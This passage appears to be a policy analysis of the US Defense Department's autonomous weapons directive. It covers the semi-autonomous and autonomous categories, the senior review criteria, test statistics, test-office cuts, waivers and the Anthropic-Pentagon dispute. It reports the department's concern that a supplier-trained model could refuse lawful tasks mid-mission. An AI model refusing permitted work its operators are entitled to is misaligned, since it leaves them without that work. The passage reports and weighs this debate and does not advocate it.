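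Some homing missiles lock on to a target only after launch, so in a narrow sense the missile picks whatever its seeker detects. The directive still classes these weapons as semi-autonomous if they rely on firing procedures that make it as likely as possible that the targets an operator chose are the only ones in view when the seeker switches on. It gives no minimum probability.

Delay makes a weapon much less likely to find its intended target. A tank driving at 40 kilometres an hour can be anywhere within about 0.7 kilometres of its last known position after one minute, an area of 1.4 square kilometres. After twenty minutes the radius is about 13 kilometres and the area is about 560 square kilometres. The seeker then has 400 times as much ground to search, because the area grows with the square of the delay. Roads and hills would shrink both areas, but the drones that arrive after a tank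 formation has scattered would still have far more ground to search than the missile with a one-minute flight.

According to Just Security, letting those drones search for the scattered tanks would arguably break the chain of human judgement, and it would be unclear whether the commander who approved the original strike was responsible for an unlawful one. The directive is probably best read to mean that the operator's selection lapses once the drones cannot tell the tanks she selected from others of the same model. After that, they are working from a description, whatever the order said at launch.

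### Five weapons

The first example is a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles while a sailor watches, ready to stop it. The gun is an autonomous weapon system because it selects and engages targets once the crew activates it. It is exempt from senior review because a person supervises it, its targets are equipment, and it protects a crewed ship against attacks that leave almost no time to respond. It would need review if the navy removed the sailor's ability to stop it, set it to fire at swimmers, or used it to attack a missile launcher on shore, which is no longer interception.

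A drone that software guides onto a tank chosen by the operator is semi-autonomous, even if the software tracks the tank, steers the final dive and times the detonation. If the drone has no autonomous mode, it is exempt from senior review. The directive also lets a semi-autonomous weapon prioritise among targets the operator has already selected. Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 drone attack on Russian airfields, seems close to this. According to Just Security, operators selected the final target groups on their screens, and the drones could use onboard computer vision to identify and prioritise targets after losing the radio signal. Under the American definitions, the drones would be semi-autonomous as long as they chose only among aircraft in the groups their operators had selected. A drone that searched another airfield for a better target would have been acting as an autonomous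 weapon.

The third weapon is a drone sent to attack any tank of one model within an area. A tank model is not a specific target group, so the drone selects its own targets, which makes it autonomous. No exemption applies because, although its targets are equipment, it uses lethal force and is not defending anything. Three senior officials must approve it before formal development and three before fielding.

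The directive does not forbid this drone, a point that officials still get wrong. In June 2026 a department official told NOTUS for *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". That cannot be right if "in the loop" means that a person must act before each attack. The directive sets out how officials can approve a fully autonomous offensive weapon, but it does not show whether they have approved one. It therefore does not support Just Security's reading that the military does not currently authorise any such weapon.

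The same model of drone can fit the second example one day and the third the next. According to a 2021 UN report, the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone, may have attacked convoys and retreating forces in Libya without a data link to an operator. This led some analysts to call it fully autonomous. The manufacturer disputes this and says a human operator is meant to carry out its precision strikes.

The fourth example is software that only ranks targets for a person to approve. The directive covers this software if it is part of a weapon. Cueing targets to an operator is a semi-autonomous function, so the weapon is exempt from senior review, but the military service must still test it under the directive and give it controls that trained operators can readily understand. If the same program runs on a headquarters computer and sends its list to many units, it can influence more attacks, but it is probably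 not a weapon system, so neither senior review nor the directive's testing rules would apply.

Finally, suppose that officials have approved a drone that finds and attacks radars, and a software update lets it attack military fuel trucks as well. The update changes the targets and the algorithms but not the hardware. The change is surely substantial, because a military fuel truck, unlike a radar, can look much like a civilian one. The old approval does not cover the new version, which must go through senior review before formal development and again before fielding.

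It is harder to say whether a smaller update needs a new review. If the update adds the signal of one newly discovered radar to the drone's library, the answer depends on which targets the officials approved. Approval for "enemy air-defence radars" would cover the new one, but approval for five named radars might not. Outsiders can't check what was approved, because the department says little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons, as DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports. Even an update that needs no new review must be tested to show that it has not weakened critical safety features.

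### What gets past the test

The directive's most obvious omission is cyber weapons. It requires senior approval for an autonomous drone that finds and bombs a radar, but not for a program that finds its own way into an air-defence network and shuts the same radar down. Michael Horowitz, the official responsible for the 2023 revision and a co-author of the 2015 paper on meaningful human control, defended this in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). He said that other policies already govern cyber systems and that the department saw no need to cover them in this directive too. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks cyber weapons have no rules, but it does not establish that the other policies require people of the same rank to approve a program that chooses its own targets.

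The other policies for free-standing targeting software look weaker. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials working on ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets and support tactical decisions. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) gives the results:

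- four of the ten said that their project's requirements did not match the department's 2021 guidelines on responsible AI;
- three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment;
- six said that their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations.

The sample of ten projects is small, includes some at an early stage, and mixes weapons with other tools, so the figures cannot show how common the problem is in decision support. Finding risks may also be a sign of careful work. The status of the guidelines is more informative. They come from a memo, and Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO's review, pointed out that a memo is not a department instruction. So while a directive covers weapons, a program that proposes whom to attack may be subject only to this memo and the general rules on buying software.

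The usual defence, that the software decides nothing because a person approves each target, holds only if that person has time to check each target and does so.

The third gap comes from the directive's wording, which defines an autonomous weapon by what it can do and a semi-autonomous weapon by what somebody intends it to do. A drone that can hunt for tanks, but that the army means to use only against tanks a soldier has chosen, seems to fit both definitions. The exemption depends on intention, because it covers weapons without any mode in which they are "intended to function as an autonomous weapon system". A company could therefore build the hunting software, and the army could put the drone into service without senior review by declaring that it will not use that software.

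It makes sense to consider intention, because a test based only on capability might class most homing missiles as autonomous, since a seeker pointed at the wrong place may lock on to the wrong thing. In case intentions change, the directive also requires the senior commanders who run operations to make sure that nobody uses or modifies an exempt weapon in a way that falls outside the exemptions without specific approval. But this rule is hardest to follow when the enemy has jammed the radio links and only the hunting mode still works. A safer test would be how easily a unit can turn the mode on. A menu setting should probably count as a mode whatever anyone intends, and software that only the manufacturer can install probably should not.

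### Sharper definitions, or a wider one

In July 2026 Just Security proposed keeping the directive's categories but making them more precise. The department would state how tightly an operator must define a specific target group, address edge cases like the scattered tanks, and say where "agentic" systems belong. The term comes from Scale AI, an American company, which describes AI agents that plan, test and carry out actions in several steps, unlike older software that only collects and correlates information. Such an agent might plan an attack, assign drones to it and revise the plan if one is lost. It is unclear which of the directive's categories would include it.

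The argument against precise rules is that they go out of date quickly. Horowitz told NOTUS that the 2023 text was written to adapt to new technology, and Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, said that a policy in this field can be out of date within six months. Manufacturers would also design weapons to avoid a fixed limit. If a group of targets stopped counting as specific after fifteen minutes, for example, companies would sell drones that arrive in fourteen. These are reasons to avoid rigid numbers, but they apply less to worked examples, which the department could revise every year. The larger weakness is that better definitions of weapon categories would not cover software that is not a weapon.

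CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, written by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande after the June order, proposes a wider definition of an autonomous weapon as any agent, whether inside a munition or running as the software that directs one, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. They argue that the lethal decision is moving from the drone to the software that commands it. Ukraine uses around 400 types of drone, and a battlefield system called Delta combines reports from drones, satellites, acoustic sensors and civilians into one picture. Bondar and Mande expect such software to eventually handle everything from detecting a target to choosing the weapon, so they would treat the whole chain from sensor to strike as a weapon system.

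The paper is right that it should not matter whether the software that selects targets runs on the drone or on a server fifty kilometres away. But the proposal's scope is unclear because the paper describes it in two ways. Under the formal definition, software that ranks targets for a person to approve is still not autonomous, since a person intervenes before the attack, so the main gap in the coverage of decision-support software would remain. The paper also says that the directive would cover any agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". That would include the ranking software, but perhaps also a program that routes ammunition trucks or forecasts the weather for a bombing raid. The officials who now review a limited set of weapons could not give each of these programs much attention.

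A system that keeps changing is also hard to approve. Delta began in 2016 as a digital map and grew one application at a time. If the whole chain is the weapon, every new sensor or type of drone modifies it, and somebody must decide each time whether the new version "substantially" differs from the approved one. Applying that test strictly would mean almost permanent review, which Bondar and Mande would presumably dislike, since they want the United States to field this software faster. If officials applied it leniently, an approval given in January could cover a very different system by December. A narrower version of their idea seems more workable. Officials would review only the component that selects targets and the limits on what it may command, and leave the maps and trucks to ordinary testing.

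Some senators have tried to regulate what the software does without deciding whether it is a weapon. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, asked the department in June how the revised directive would guard against the risks of using targeting recommendations from AI. The Senate's draft of the annual defence bill would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", although NOTUS notes that it does not say what that judgement would involve. A provision by Senator Mark Kelly, also a Democrat, is meant to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). Rules like these would cover a headquarters program that the directive does not. They were not law in late July, when the bill was stalled in the Senate after a vote to begin debate failed by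 50 to 46, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*.

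## What do the senior officials check before they approve a weapon?

The 2023 directive lists seven matters for the three officials to verify before formal development and seven before fielding. It sets no numerical pass mark for any of them, so the decision depends heavily on what testers and lawyers can show the officials.

### The officials and their staff

Two of the three officials are the same both times. The under secretary for policy oversees the department's policy on autonomous weapons, including sales abroad, and receives the requests for approval. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff gives the military's view on whether forces need the weapon and how they would use it in combat.

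The third official who reviews a weapon before development is the under secretary for research and engineering, whose office oversees testing during design and evaluates the risk of failure. The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, who is in charge of buying and maintaining equipment, replaces that official in the review before fielding, so the official who approved the test plans has no vote on whether the results are good enough.

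All three must approve, so any one of them can stop a weapon. The text does not explain what happens if they disagree.

A permanent working group prepares the case for the senior officials. Its members represent the three under secretaries, the general counsel (the department's chief lawyer), the chief AI officer, the director of operational testing, and four parts of the Joint Staff, including the chairman's lawyers. Only government employees and serving military personnel may join. Horowitz told Breaking Defense in January 2023 that the group would "put the paper package together" and that the senior reviewers would still make the decision.

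The group also helps a service find problems in a weapon before the review, when a confusing display is cheaper to fix. But its members then advise the officials who judge the weapon, and they may be reluctant to criticise a design they helped improve. Paul Scharre told Breaking Defense that the 2012 version did not make clear whom a service should approach or how to start a review, so the group did at least solve a practical problem.

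### From plans to results

The table matches the two lists by subject. Five subjects are on both lists, and each list has two of its own.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgement | Demonstrations have shown that controls, doctrine and training let them do so, with care and within the law |
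| Time and area | The weapon is designed to finish attacks within the intended limits, or else break off or ask | Not listed |
| Risk to non-targets | The design and the plan for its use account for this risk | Not listed |
| Failure and tampering | The design reduces the chance and the consequences of failure | The safeguards are in the weapon, and a monitoring system is in place |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
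| Training | Not listed | Operators and commanders have adequate training and doctrine, and use them |
| Display and controls | Not listed | Trained operators can readily understand them |
| AI principles | Plans exist to follow them | Use of the AI will follow them |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed the full review |

The drone described earlier, which hunts armoured vehicles in an area its commander chooses, is an example. Before development, the officials see a design in which the drone stores the area's boundary and a time limit, and stops hunting when it reaches either. Before fielding, they should see records of exercises in which ordinary soldiers set the boundary correctly, understood what the drone was doing, and called off attacks when the target turned out to be wrong.

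The department's AI principles, adopted in 2020, require AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" includes the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways, and testers can check for this ability. But even at the fielding stage, the officials only have to verify that use of the AI "will be consistent" with the principles, which is a prediction rather than a result.

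The second list, for fielding, also omits time, area and risk to non-targets, which is odd. It is easier to test whether a built drone stays within its boundary than whether a design would, and the result matters more. The directive's general policy requires tests to give "sufficient confidence" that weapons stay within their limits, so officials could hardly ignore a failed boundary test. A revision should still add these subjects to the fielding list.

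The directive defines failure broadly, to include human error, jamming, decoys and unforeseen battlefield situations as well as broken parts and bad code. A service therefore cannot excuse an attack on a bus by showing that the program ran as written. However, "minimizing" failure means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, and the directive does not define what level is acceptable. Under the directive, the under secretary for research oversees the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. It also calls for stronger evidence where a mistake would do more harm.

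### What the lawyers ask

The service that wants the weapon arranges the legal review, in coordination with the general counsel. Lawyers who review weapons traditionally ask whether a treaty or custom forbids this type of weapon, whether it would cause suffering that serves no military purpose, and whether it is indiscriminate by nature, meaning nobody can direct it at a specific military target.

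The first two are easy for our drone, which has an ordinary warhead and belongs to a class that no treaty specifically bans. The third is much harder for the drone than for an artillery shell. Lawyers can judge a shell by how far from the aiming point it tends to land. The drone may hit what it aims at and still hit the wrong target, so the lawyers need to know how often it mistakes each kind of civilian vehicle for an armoured one, and how many of each kind it is likely to encounter. They might reasonably find the drone lawful in an empty desert but object to its use in a town.

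Most of that information does not exist at the preliminary review, when lawyers have a design and an intended use but few test results. The quality of the full review depends on the quality of the tests that follow. The directive also requires a legal review when a service modifies a weapon, so an update that adds fuel trucks to the targets of a weapon that hunts radars should go back to the lawyers, even if somebody decides it does not need another senior review.

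### What the operator sees

The directive requires the display and controls to be readily understandable to trained operators, for example by showing which actions the operator has to take and which the weapon will take by itself. They must also give clear feedback on the weapon's status, and there must be clear procedures for switching its functions on and off.

A good display might show that the drone is searching, that it has found a match and will dive in eight seconds unless the operator stops it, or that it has lost its link and can no longer receive an order to stop. The last message is the most important, because an operator who doesn't know the link is down may think she is still supervising the drone.

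Status feedback shows the operator how the machine is working, but not whether it has found a tank or a bus. The directive also calls for technology that "relevant personnel" can audit and explain, but they could be engineers who study the recording the next day. So a service could meet all three display requirements with a screen that never shows why the software chose a target. The first item on the fielding list is the better safeguard, because it requires a demonstration that the whole arrangement allows appropriate judgement. A demanding official could insist on trials in which the drone sometimes picks the wrong vehicle, and ask for a count of how often operators notice in time.

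### What 300 clean trials prove

The directive requires every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon to go through verification and validation, whichever purchasing route the service takes. Verification checks that engineers built what the specification describes, and validation checks that the weapon suits its intended job. Developmental tests are meant to reveal faults while the design can still change. In operational tests, ordinary troops use the weapon in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who takes countermeasures. Testers must also look for unexpected behaviour and repeatedly try to break into the software.

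Suppose testers fly the drone, with a dummy warhead, past 300 civilian vehicles and it attacks none of them. Let *p* be the true probability that it attacks a civilian vehicle it meets. If the trials are independent, the probability of no attacks in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance, so we set the expression equal to 0.05 and solve:

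*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 300 trials, the bound is about 1%. To lower it to 0.1%, testers need about 3,000 trials without a mistake. A single mistake in 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6%, and testers would then need roughly 470 trials in total, with no second mistake, to bring it back to 1%.

A drone that attacks 1% of the civilian vehicles it passes has about a one-in-three chance of attacking at least one if it passes 40. At 0.1%, the chance is about 4%. Officials therefore need to ask whether a failure rate is per flight or per vehicle. If each flight passes dozens of vehicles, one failure in a hundred flights is a much lower rate than one failure in a hundred vehicles.

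They should also ask how independent the trials were. If testers made ten passes over each of thirty lorries on one sunny afternoon, and the software always gave the same answer for the same lorry, the 300 passes count as only thirty trials, and the bound is closer to 10%. Averages can also hide conditions that were tested too little. If only 20 of the 300 trials took place at dusk, the bound for dusk is about 14%, so the software could confuse buses with troop carriers at dusk much more often than the overall bound implies.

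Simulation makes it easy to run 3,000 trials, or three million. But the bound then applies only to the simulated world, and if the simulator shows only clean buses, the trials won't show how the drone responds to a muddy one. Real flights are still necessary, partly to check that the drone makes the same mistakes in the air as in the simulator.

### Why a clean record goes out of date

This arithmetic assumes that future encounters will resemble the trials, but an enemy has good reason to make them different. Suppose the drone fails only when a certain pattern of netting covers a vehicle, which happens once in 10,000 random encounters. The drone could easily complete 3,000 random trials without failing. But an enemy who discovers the pattern can cover his vehicles with it, and the drone may then fail against them almost every time. A team trying to fool the drone is more likely to find such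 a weakness than further random trials are, although one may still exist even if the team finds nothing.

Even without an enemy, a change of setting can raise the drone's error rate above its rate in testing. If the drone attacks one model of civilian lorry 5% of the time and makes no other mistakes, its overall error rate depends on how common that lorry is. On a test range where one vehicle in fifty is that model, the error rate would be 0.1%, and the drone would have about a 74% chance of completing 300 trials without a mistake. On a supply road where half the vehicles are that model, its error rate would be 2.5%, 25 times as high.

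This matters for the counter-drone memo of September 2026, although the memo covers ordinary checks, not senior review. ExecutiveGov reports that approvers must use test results from other services or agencies to speed up approval for commanders who face the same threat. They must also issue interim approvals when testing points to low or manageable risk. Reusing results saves time and often makes sense, but the danger to bystanders can differ even when the threat is the same. The same small drone may threaten a desert base and a city airport, and a shot that misses it is likely to endanger more people near the airport.

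The 300 trials tested the old program, so they may not show how the drone will behave after a software update. Engineers may have good reason to think that a change to the battery warning cannot affect target recognition, but retraining the recognition software could change how it classifies any vehicle. The directive requires safety tests after each change, and these must use automated tools where feasible and look for new operating states. The drone's operating states might include searching, tracking, diving and breaking off. If an update lets the drone go straight from losing its link to diving, it changes the permitted moves between states without adding a new state, and the test office may order a new operational test of the whole weapon.

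Before fielding a weapon, officials must verify that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Quick corrections are essential against an enemy who adapts, but each one weakens the evidence the officials relied on, and the directive does not resolve this conflict. A partial solution is to keep a large library of past scenes, test every new version on all of them, and reserve real flights for the functions that changed.

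AI coding tools will probably make updates more frequent. Department rules in force since 8 September 2026 treat AI-generated code as unverified and require a person to review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. A reviewer who reads the code can catch an error in the boundary check, but is much less likely to find out how a retrained recognition program will classify a muddy bus.

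Officials must also verify before fielding that a monitoring system is ready to detect changes in the weapon's surroundings, data and use. The service must then arrange monitoring with the research under secretary and the test office to identify when the weapon needs more tests. But the approval has no expiry date, and the directive doesn't require the service to report the results to the three officials who approved fielding. Those officials would have to review the weapon again only if somebody decided that it had changed substantially.

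The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would create a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It would also write the existing review process into law and require weapons to record the data and logic behind target selection, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). These records would help testers find out why, for example, a drone dived at a bus. House and Senate committee leaders were still negotiating a final bill after Thanksgiving, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*.

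### The office that checks the tests

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation does much of this work. Congress created the office in 1983 after scandals over badly tested weapons. It reports to the defence secretary and to Congress, so it does not depend on the services whose weapons it assesses. Under the 2023 directive, it oversees standards for realistic testing of autonomous weapons, sets standards for collecting data after fielding, and evaluates whether weapons on its oversight list have met the testing standards.

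On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, and ended its contractor support. In the memo, quoted by Military Times (2025), he wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed weapons delivery. He expected to save $300 million a year.

Sources disagree about how large the office was before the cuts. A defence official told DefenseScoop that it had 82 civilians and 12 military personnel. The table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) adds up to 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026. But Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) says the office started with 126 authorised posts, a figure also from GAO. By GAO's table, the office was back to about half its original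 civilian posts by January.

Staffing recovered unevenly. Cyber assessment fell from ten posts to five, then returned to nine. Land and expeditionary warfare, which would presumably cover an army drone, fell from 19 to four and recovered only to five. Military Times reports that the office also lost its emerging technologies directorate and the senior deputies who ranked roughly level with a two-star general. Testers now have less standing to tell a general that his weapon is not ready.

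The number of programmes on the oversight list fell from 265 in the 2024 fiscal year to 173 in 2025. Some programmes had finished testing, merged or ended, so staff cuts do not explain the whole fall. The number of programmes per authorised civilian post still rose, from about three before the cuts to about 3.8 in January 2026. Staff told GAO that they had to cover more programmes, or subjects in which they lacked expertise, and that this raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented faults. The loss of a support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months.

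The order left the office's legal duties in place, but the office oversees only some programmes. In February 2026 its list included only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a fast purchasing route called the middle tier of acquisition. The services must still test any autonomous weapon they buy this way, but if the weapon is not on the list, the directive does not make the office responsible for judging whether the tests were adequate. Staff worried that services might choose the fast route to avoid operational testing, but GAO did not identify a faulty weapon that got through because of the cuts.

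The case for a smaller office is that independent checks take time and troops may need a weapon now. GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*, former officials said the cuts could speed up fielding but might remove essential independent oversight. Hegseth described the tradeoff in November 2025: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." That aim is reasonable for a late but simple product like a truck, but less convincing for an autonomous weapon, because if testers miss a recognition fault, it becomes an operational risk as soon as a unit launches the weapon.

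Critics also say that the department has not justified the cuts. In an August letter, the Office of Senator Warren (2026) put them at about 74% of staff and almost 80% of the budget, and said that by May 2026 the department had given Congress no analysis to support them. The 2026 defence act requires the secretary to request enough money for the office to do its duties. Yet the Arms Control Association reports that the latest Pentagon request would cut the office's budget by two-thirds, while the Senate's draft bill would have the same office ensure that autonomous weapons work as expected against an enemy that adapts.

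Outsiders can also see less of the office's work, because by 31 July 2026 it had removed its unclassified annual reports from public view. A department official said that adversaries could use AI tools to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses from the reports, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). The concern is plausible, since scattered facts can reveal more when combined. But it is a better reason to remove sensitive details than to withdraw whole reports, some of which had been public for years.

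### The waiver

The deputy secretary of defense, the department's second most senior civilian, can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". A waiver can cover either of the two reviews or both, according to Breaking Defense. Any one of the four officials who take part in the reviews may request a waiver, and the text does not require the others to agree. An under secretary who expected a colleague to block a weapon could therefore request one.

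There are good reasons for such a rule. If an enemy begins to jam every radio link on a front, troops may need a drone that works without one before officials can finish a review. But the Department of Defense text does not define "urgent", require conditions such as a smaller area of use, or require the weapon to go through the missed review later. It also does not limit how long a waiver lasts, so one granted for a single battle could in principle last for the life of the weapon.

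As worded, the waiver removes only the senior approvals and the checks that go with them. The service must still test the weapon, obtain a legal review, and design it so that people can exercise appropriate judgement. An independent test office is more important under a waiver, because three senior officials no longer have to verify that the service has met these requirements.

Congress has added one outside check. The Congressional Research Service reports that the 2026 defence act requires the department to notify Congress of any waiver under the directive. Notification lets legislators ask questions, but it does not end a waiver. A better rule would make each waiver expire after a fixed period, perhaps six months, unless the three officials have completed the review by then. Commanders could still get the weapon in an emergency.

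## How has the American review worked in practice?

The Department of Defense has apparently never named a weapon that its senior officials approved, rejected or let through by waiver. Fourteen years after the first directive, the public record is a few remarks to journalists and campaigners, and the clearest of them were made before the directive was rewritten in 2023.

### From "none" to "no comment"

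In March 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review," according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*. Before the 2023 rewrite, Horowitz confirmed in FedScoop's *Pentagon's autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* that no part of the department had yet triggered the full process.

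Officials' answers changed as soon as the new version took effect. On 30 January 2023 they briefed groups affiliated with the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. When the groups asked how the department had used the process, the officials replied that they could not comment on specific weapons, according to Breaking Defense. Horowitz gave DefenseScoop the same answer that summer. In August a senior official who works on autonomy said that the department had started the process and was applying the rigour of the new version, but would not give details because they were secret. A spokesperson declined again in September and gave no reason. No later disclosure seems to give more detail about a particular weapon or the total number of reviews and waivers.

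By the time of the 2019 statement, automatic guns had protected American warships for decades, but these autonomous weapons are exempt from review. The services may have built nothing that required review, or they may have wrongly treated some weapons as exempt. They may also have left the choice of targets to soldiers partly to avoid review, in which case the requirement influenced weapon design even though no review took place.

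The change from "none" to "no comment" is only weak evidence that there was a case to hide by 2023. An agency that answers "none" until it has a case reveals that case when it stops answering, so it has a reason to stop earlier. The August remark is better evidence because the official claimed the process was under way. But that could mean only that the working group had begun to look at proposals, and it does not show that anyone approved a weapon.

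Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the review is strict. Even an approval rate would be hard to interpret. If the officials had approved twenty out of twenty requests, they might be lax, or the working group might already have fixed the bad designs and persuaded the services to drop the hopeless ones. It would be more useful to know how many proposals the services changed or withdrew, and how long each case took. The department could publish such totals without naming a weapon. A well-informed enemy might learn a good deal from a total of one, but publishing five-year totals would reduce that risk.

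### What Congress receives

Congress is entitled to more information than the public. Under the defence act for 2024, the 30-day notice to Congress of any change to the directive must describe the change and explain the reasons for it. The act for 2025 requires a "comprehensive report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapon systems" every year until the end of 2029, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The 2026 act also requires notice of waivers.

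If the department complies, some legislators and their staff should know about every waiver and every approval of a lethal autonomous weapon. But the annual report's wording does not clearly include refusals. The report would also miss a weapon that a service had wrongly classed as semi-autonomous, which is the kind of mistake a committee would most want to find. Congress could ask to see the buyers' records of why each weapon is exempt from senior review.

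### "Any lawful use"

In an AI strategy dated 9 January 2026, Hegseth told the department to require its AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The Arms Control Association reads the order as implying that the department would reconsider its earlier restraints.

The directive allows autonomous weapons once the officials approve them. The Congressional Research Service notes that, as of April 2026, Congress had not legislated on the department's use of AI models or on the models' reliability. Because the law excludes very little, a contract that permits any lawful use leaves the decision on autonomous weapons almost entirely to the department's own procedures.

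Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, refused these terms. In July 2025, it, Google, OpenAI and xAI had each won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy bars customers from using Claude to design weapons. The Congressional Research Service cites reports that the military used Claude in the January 2026 operation to capture the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic reportedly asked how the Pentagon was using the model, and officials began to worry that the company would object to some operations. They asked to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic was reportedly willing to adapt its policies, except on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

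Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the exception for weapons by saying that today's most advanced AI systems were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, though he said autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence. He accepted that the military, not private companies, must make operational decisions, and described the exceptions as limits on broad areas of use, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*.

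The department argued that the company's restrictions could compromise military operations. If a supplier decides what a model will refuse to do, a commander may discover mid-mission that the software will not carry out a lawful task. On 3 March Hegseth formally found that Claude's presence in department systems was a significant supply-chain risk and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. The department then ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in department work.

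A supplier's power to interfere is a serious concern, but it is a weak argument against a limit that both sides know about before they sign. If the department disliked the limit, it could buy another model, and it already had contracts with three other companies. Anthropic's position also has a practical weakness, because a company outside a classified network can't easily tell whether its model is helping to plan a mission or has become part of a weapon that chooses targets, particularly if one program picks which tanks to attack and another assigns the drones.

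In April 2026 there was no public evidence that the department was using Claude, or any comparable model, inside an autonomous weapon, so the dispute was about future uses. Senior review should test Amodei's claim. If he is right, a weapon built on such a model should fail the review before fielding, and until the models improve the contract limit would block little that the review would allow. If officials would approve the weapon anyway, they and the supplier disagree about evidence that outsiders cannot see. The limit is most useful if the review is weak, because it could then block weapons that the review should have rejected.

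The courts have ruled on what counts as a supply-chain risk, but not on whether these models are fit for weapons. Two courts reached different results under two statutes. On 27 August a federal judge in California set aside one designation, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). The statute in that case requires sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", and the judge found that it does not cover a company enforcing its contract in good faith.

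On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that the statute behind that designation covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product's design or operation. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, whatever the motive.

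Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. According to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*, the company argued that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively covers every government contractor, and that the designation was retaliation for its public statements on AI safety. The worry about other contractors is understandable because AI developers commonly train their models to refuse some requests.

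The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a weak basis for a forecast. As of early December, the September ruling still seemed to be the latest decision.

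The department may not have applied "any lawful use" evenly. OpenAI said in July that its Pentagon contracts allow no use of its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That sounds close to the exception Anthropic wanted. But the clause is a concession only if OpenAI can enforce it independently and it does more than repeat what law and department policy already require. OpenAI's public wording leaves this open.

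### The revision that has not appeared

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, requires the directive to be rewritten within 90 days and reviewed every year. The deadline for the rewrite fell on 3 September.

The new text must be consistent with the memorandum's general policies. These require agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but to adopt only AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. A strict reading would exclude a drone that nobody can reach after the enemy has jammed its link, while a loose one would allow it if the software could be corrected before the next launch. The memorandum does not mention senior review, so the department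 could keep it, narrow it or drop it.

The department's position in the Anthropic dispute is now general policy. Under the memorandum, agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can block or disable AI that the armed forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Agency heads may grant exceptions for up to a year and must report each one to the president's advisers within 30 days. The time limit and reporting requirement keep exceptions from becoming permanent unnoticed, and a revised directive could apply both to waivers of senior review.

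The department does not seem to have issued the revision by early December, so nobody outside the department can say what it will change. It may be late. Part of the new policy could also be secret, since the memorandum called for a classified annex within the same 90 days.

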